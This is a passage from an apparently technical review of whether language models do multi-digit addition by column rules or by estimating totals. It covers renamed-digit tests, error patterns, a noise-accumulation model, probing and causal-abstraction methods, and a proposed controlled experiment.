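Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not grasped the rule of addition. The drop shows that their skill depends on the usual digits, but a model can know column addition and still fail this test. Its knowledge that 6 + 6 makes 12 is tied to the tokens for those digits. With letters, it has to find the entry for e + e in the prompt, remember the carry and repeat this for every column. If it got each column right 90% of the time, it would get about 12% of 20-digit sums right. The letters may also be hard to separate, because many models combine neighbouring letters into one token.

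Renaming is a fairer test for implications, because chaining them requires no table of facts about particular symbols.

When Yan and colleagues mapped digits to other digits, Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3% of sums with up to three digits right. When they mapped digits to letters, it got 29% or 55% of such sums right, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. The model had seen digits many times before, so unfamiliar tokens don't explain all of its errors. The old meaning of each digit probably interfered with the new one.

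In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) found much higher accuracy with a different kind of renaming. They replaced digits with meaningless strings such as "ahxa", separated the strings with spaces, and told the models which digit each one stood for. GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got all of them right, whereas versions of the same two models had scored 10% and 16% in the other study. The difference shows that the earlier failures depended heavily on how researchers set up the renaming. Success on the new sums doesn't show that the models could add in the new notation, because the sums had only three to five digits and the models could translate them into ordinary digits before adding.

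The meaning of the new symbols also affected accuracy. When the symbols were words that together formed a question with a one-word answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 40%, although it always attempted the calculation. The reasoning model o1 still scored 94%.

The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored far above the others, at 56%, so the studies can't show whether 2026 models still fail. On ordinary digits, the best models in Mohsenvand's 2026 test failed only on very long sums.

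### Swapping the two numbers

A model that has learned addition should give the same answer for A + B and B + A. Yan and colleagues tested models on 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders and counted how often a model got one order right and the other wrong. For three small models, this happened in about 20% of pairs on average.

An unreliable calculator would also produce such mismatches. If a model gets a share $p$ of all sums right, and its errors on the two orders are unrelated, it will get the first order right and the second wrong in $p(1-p)$ of pairs. Applying this formula to the paper's own accuracy figures gives the following comparison:

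| Model | Accuracy | Mismatches expected from unrelated errors | Mismatches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% |

The comparison is approximate, because the accuracy figures come from runs with more random sampling. Still, the mismatches add little information beyond accuracy. In ten runs with random sampling, Llama 3 8B had only one pair that it always got right in one order and always got wrong in the other. Llama 3.1 8B had 6 such pairs and Qwen2.5-7B had 151.

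Checking whether a model gives the same answer to a + b and b + a can't separate the two strategies. A column rule and a fitted function that depends only on the total both give the same answer for either order.

### Longer numbers and unseen digits

Yan and colleagues also expected the accuracy of a model that follows one rule to stay level or fall steadily as numbers get longer. Many models instead got worse at four to six digits and better again at eight to ten. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models use different heuristics for different lengths. The rebound is weak in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model for which they print results at each length. Its accuracy fell from 99% at one digit to 79% at nine, stayed there until 13 digits, and fell to 58% at 20.

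Tokenization may cause part of the irregularity. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, which leaves a shorter group at the end of other numbers. The way a model receives its input can therefore produce an uneven curve, even if the model applies the same rule throughout.

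Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, trained models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on slightly longer ones. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76% of sums in that range right but none with numbers of 21 or more digits. With added labels marking each digit's column, it got 92% right within the training range, 73% at one or two digits beyond it, and 34% at three or four beyond it. The labels contain no information about carries, so a large part of the original failure must have come from lining up the digits, which a model has to do before it can apply any rule.

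Good results on longer numbers aren't conclusive either. Barman and colleagues use Saul Kripke's example of "quus", a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 can't tell from past answers which function they have been using. However long the test sums are, some other function gives the same answers as addition on all of them. Researchers therefore have a reason to look inside the network, where they can check whether the same components handle every column of digits.

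A correct answer may also come from a different procedure than the one the model writes out. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked for every intermediate state. The model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but listed all the states correctly for only 24 of them.

Tests that leave out a symbol instead of a length give mixed evidence. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), small networks trained on arithmetic with positive digits could not extend it to zero, but they could handle other digits left out in a similar way. A general inability to handle new symbols therefore doesn't explain the failure. Zero may be hard because it lies outside the range of the training numbers, where a fitted function would be expected to fail, or because it is the only digit that leaves a number unchanged when added.

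Testing on held-out regions avoids new lengths and symbols. But leaving squares out of the training data for the binary models and GPT-2 also removed combinations of high digits, which makes errors inside those squares harder to interpret.

### The size and pattern of errors

In 4,789 + 3,456 = 8,245, every column except the highest produces a carry. A model that drops the carry into the tens gets 8,235, which is off by exactly 10. Dropping the carry into the hundreds gives 8,145, off by exactly 100, and dropping the carry into the thousands gives 7,245, off by exactly 1,000. A model that only estimates the total should instead produce scattered near misses such as 8,239, 8,251 or 8,262.

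This contrast doesn't hold when a model combines an estimate with exact digits. Suppose it takes the thousands digit from an estimate and works out the remaining digits separately. If the correct sum is 8,245, the model writes 7,245 only when its estimate is more than 245 too low. But 4,789 + 3,214 is 8,003, so an estimate of 7,999, which is only 4 too low, changes the first digit from 8 to 7. If the other digits are right, the model writes 7,003, the same answer as if it had dropped a carry. An error of exactly 1,000 is therefore much better evidence of a dropped carry in the first sum than in the second.

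Bie and colleagues examined such errors in six large models, using 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. One of the two kinds of mistake they looked for was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. They counted an error as misalignment only if the first six digits of the model's answer matched a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

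In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, counting any incoming carry. For example, answering 7,003 instead of 8,003 to 4,789 + 3,214 is a close carry error, because the hundreds column adds up to 10. Dropping a carry in 4,789 + 3,456 would not count, because the columns that carry add up to 15, 14 and 12.

| Model | Errors of either kind | More common kind |
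|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |

The other three models ranged from 55.6% to 77.5%. Misalignment is hard to explain as an estimate of the total, since the answer can be several times too large. It suggests a procedure that works on digits but takes some from the wrong place. The size of the shift supports this reading. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which receive digits in groups of three, most often shifted by three places, while the Gemini models usually shifted by one.

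Close carry errors are more ambiguous. Errors when a column makes 9 or 10 were far more common than other carrying errors, whereas a model that sometimes drops a carry should drop it as often at 15 as at 10. One possible reason is that the model estimates whether the lower digits reach the next round number, which is hardest near the boundary. *AI-rithmetic* also cites work by Baeumel and colleagues (2025) that attributes such errors to a limited ability to anticipate cascading carries.

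The two explanations predict different errors. In 4,789 + 3,214, the hundreds digits add to 9, and a carry from the tens brings them to 10. A model that looks only one column ahead would miss the resulting carry into the thousands. In 4,711 + 3,312 = 8,023, the hundreds digits add to 10 without a carry, so the same model would get the thousands digit right, but an estimate that is 24 too low would still put the total below 8,000. The published counts combine these two cases, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

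The prompt asked for just the answer, but reasoning models may have worked through the sum first. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right with maximal reasoning but 76.6% with minimal reasoning. Errors from the two settings could reflect different procedures, so they should be counted separately.

In size comparisons, a common sign of approximation is that accuracy falls as the numbers get closer. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports this effect in a language model that had to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 97% when one number was half the other and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. Accuracy fell in the same way, from 93% to 62%, when the model had to decide whether a sum exceeded a third number. But close numbers often share their first digit, so a model that compares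 digits from left to right would also find them harder. Testing the model on pairs like 399 and 401 and pairs like 310 and 390 would help separate the two explanations. The first pair is closer in value, but a model that compares digits from left to right can decide it one digit sooner.

### Accumulating noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model can use a correct procedure and still fail on long inputs. They assume that its attention deviates slightly from what the procedure requires. As the input gets longer, these deviations add up in the vector used to select the next token. When the accumulated error passes a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

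They describe the error as a random vector with $q$ components, whose typical size grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. The probability that it stays below the threshold, and so the expected accuracy, is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)$$

Here $r$ measures the noise, $q$ is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the model could plausibly go, and $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. With $q=2$, the formula simplifies to

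$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^{2})}$$

If $r$ is 0.0004, accuracy stays high at first and then drops quickly, from 99.8% at 20 digits to 63% at 50 and 22% at 100. If every digit instead had the same independent chance of error, and accuracy at 50 digits were still 63%, accuracy would be 83% at 20 digits and 40% at 100.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and list reversal. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit algorithm, that model's results did fit the formula. The researchers suspect that without this instruction, the model switches between algorithms at different lengths.

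A sharp drop on long inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule. But the good fit doesn't show that the model has one, because many mechanisms could produce a smooth curve that two adjustable numbers can match. The researchers also acknowledge that a curve in which the noise grows more slowly fits about as well. Another of their experiments tested the cause more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which marks every digit with its place. It then multiplied better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt, which suggests that finding the right digits was a large part of the difficulty.

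The account seems to conflict with *AI-rithmetic*, which found that close carry errors are largely independent. For sums with 15 close carries, the number that a model got right before its first error roughly matched what independent coin tosses would produce, though some models did better than predicted on the last carry. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula based on independent errors fits their data badly. Both findings could be right if the chance of an error rises with the length of the sum but is similar for all the close carries within one sum.

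### Quantities that a network contains but does not pass on

Probes can find a plausible intermediate result that plays no part in the route a researcher has in mind. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrate this with a task that has an obvious formula. The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

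$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=500$, $B=7$ and $D=2$, the formula gives $7^2 = 49$, then $500/49 \approx 10.2$. Rounding down gives 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A network that followed the formula would have to hold 49, 10.2 and 10 somewhere before it answered.

The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from training.

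Linear probes found all the expected quantities, in a sensible order. At the token for $D$, they recovered $B^D$ perfectly after the first layer and explained 96% of the variation in both $N/B^D$ and its rounded value two layers later. The final answer became readable late in the network, at the output positions. Predicting these quantities directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 25% to 50% of the variation, so the inputs alone didn't account for the probes' success. But many of the quantities were also readable from the networks before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards.

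Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions obtain from the token for $D$, first by blocking attention from the outputs to this token. Blocking it in the last six layers barely changed accuracy, but blocking it in the first two lowered accuracy to 73%, and blocking it in every layer lowered it to 32%. The information from the early layers therefore mattered most, although the rounded quotient was easiest to read in slightly later layers.

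The researchers identified this information with a swap. They ran the network on a second prompt and let the outputs read the token for $D$ from that run, while everything else came from the original prompt. If the outputs were reading $N/B^D$ from that token, a different $N$ or $B$ in the second prompt should change the answer.

| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer kept | Answer of the second prompt given |
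|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.8% |

Along this route, the network passed the outputs only the digit position to report, although the quotient was also present at that token.

The researchers also looked for a small set of attention connections that could do the task by itself. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still got 93% of the answers right. Most of these connections carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ separately to the output positions, where the networks combined them late.

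This result doesn't entirely rule out the formula. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the network might compute a quotient there. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the network is symbolic or numerical. It does show how easily one could mistake a list of readable quantities, in the right order, for evidence of a step-by-step algorithm.

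### Causal abstraction

Darade and Thorat relate their result to causal abstraction, a stricter standard that Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a small program with named variables, then specify which vectors in the network correspond to each variable. Swapping in a vector from another run should then change the network's answer in the same way that setting the corresponding variable to its value from that run changes the program's answer.

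When a program adds 47 + 36 column by column, it stores a carry of 1 from the units column. For 41 + 35, the carry is 0. If a vector in the network represents the carry, copying that vector from the run on 41 + 35 into the run on 47 + 36 should change the answer from 83 to 73. The units digit should stay 3 because it doesn't depend on the carry. Copying the vector from 58 + 29, which also has a carry of 1, should leave the answer at 83. Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of problems and report how often the network's answer matches the program's output when its carry is swapped in the same way.

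The standard is strict because the program predicts a specific answer for every swap, including swaps that should have no effect. Few arithmetic experiments come close to meeting it. The DISCOVER edits to numbers in GPT-OSS usually gave the predicted answer, but they tested how the model stores its inputs, not how it adds them. Dalton's attempts to swap a carry in Olmo mostly failed.

Researchers can also write approximation as a program, with a variable for the estimated total instead of the carry, then test both programs on the same network and compare their scores. The comparison is fair only if they search equally hard for each program's vectors and test on new problems, because a flexible enough search will find vectors that match almost any program on the examples it used.

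### A matched experiment

The arithmetic and logic models also differed in their data and training, and better tests do not remove this difficulty. An experiment could avoid it by giving both kinds of model identical prompts. The following design is a proposal, not a published study.

Each prompt lists definitions in shuffled order, followed by a starting letter, such as `B=A+07,F=E+09,A=12,C=B+15,E=35|A`. Here the chain runs from A to B to C. In the logic task, the model must name the letter at the end of the chain, C, and can ignore the numbers. In the arithmetic task, it must give the final value, 12 + 7 + 15 = 34. Real prompts would contain three chains of different lengths, so the model can't find the end just by looking for a letter that no other definition uses. Every digit would be a separate token, so the model could use a column rule but wouldn't have to.

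The same six-layer transformer would learn each task in two ways, from answers alone and from written steps. In the written steps, the logic model would output A, B, C, and the arithmetic model would output A 12, B 19, C 34. A third version could output the same number of blank tokens before answering, to separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of the extra computation they allow. Each version needs at least ten runs from different random starting points, because Maltoni and Ferrara's small logic network succeeded in only about a fifth of its runs.

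To test arithmetic, researchers would remove one of two sets of additions from the training data. The first set pairs a number from 40 to 59 with a number from 10 to 29, which forms a solid block of values. The second pairs a number ending in 4 or 5 with one ending in 1 or 2, so it is spread over the whole range. Each set removes four pairs of digits from one column. A fitted function should have trouble only with the first set. A model with a separate table for each column should have trouble with both, and a model that applies one table everywhere should have trouble with neither. For the logic task, researchers would remove certain pairs of letters, which should not affect a general lookup rule.

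The researchers would then test the mechanism directly by changing the model's activations. For 19 + 15 = 34, if the model adds by columns, replacing the activations that encode the carry with those from a sum without a carry should change the answer to 24. If the model estimates, shifting its activations slightly along the direction that encodes the total should change the answer to 33 or 35. In models that write out their steps, the researchers would also change the written 19 to 29 and check whether the next total becomes 44.

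Tests should check the intermediate totals, not just the final answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that small pretrained models often copy their answer from a fixed place in the written steps. Even after the researchers shuffled the steps of new word problems, two models kept 73% and 81% of their performance. A model that copies the last number in its steps would appear to follow them perfectly, however it produced them.

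| Result | Account it would favour |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic models estimate and logic models look up rules, with or without written steps | The task determines the strategy |
| Models with written steps use exact rules in both tasks, while the others estimate or use shortcuts | The written steps determine the strategy |
| With written steps, the arithmetic model follows the chain exactly but still estimates each sum | The steps organise the work, and the task determines how the model carries out each one |
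| All successful models use exact rules | The earlier contrast came from differences in data or network design |

The logic model trained without written steps may not learn the task at all, as happened with the implications, and a model that performs at chance has no strategy to compare. Training on many short chains might prevent this. If it doesn't, the researchers could begin with written steps and gradually remove them, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication, but they would then be testing a model that had learned from steps.
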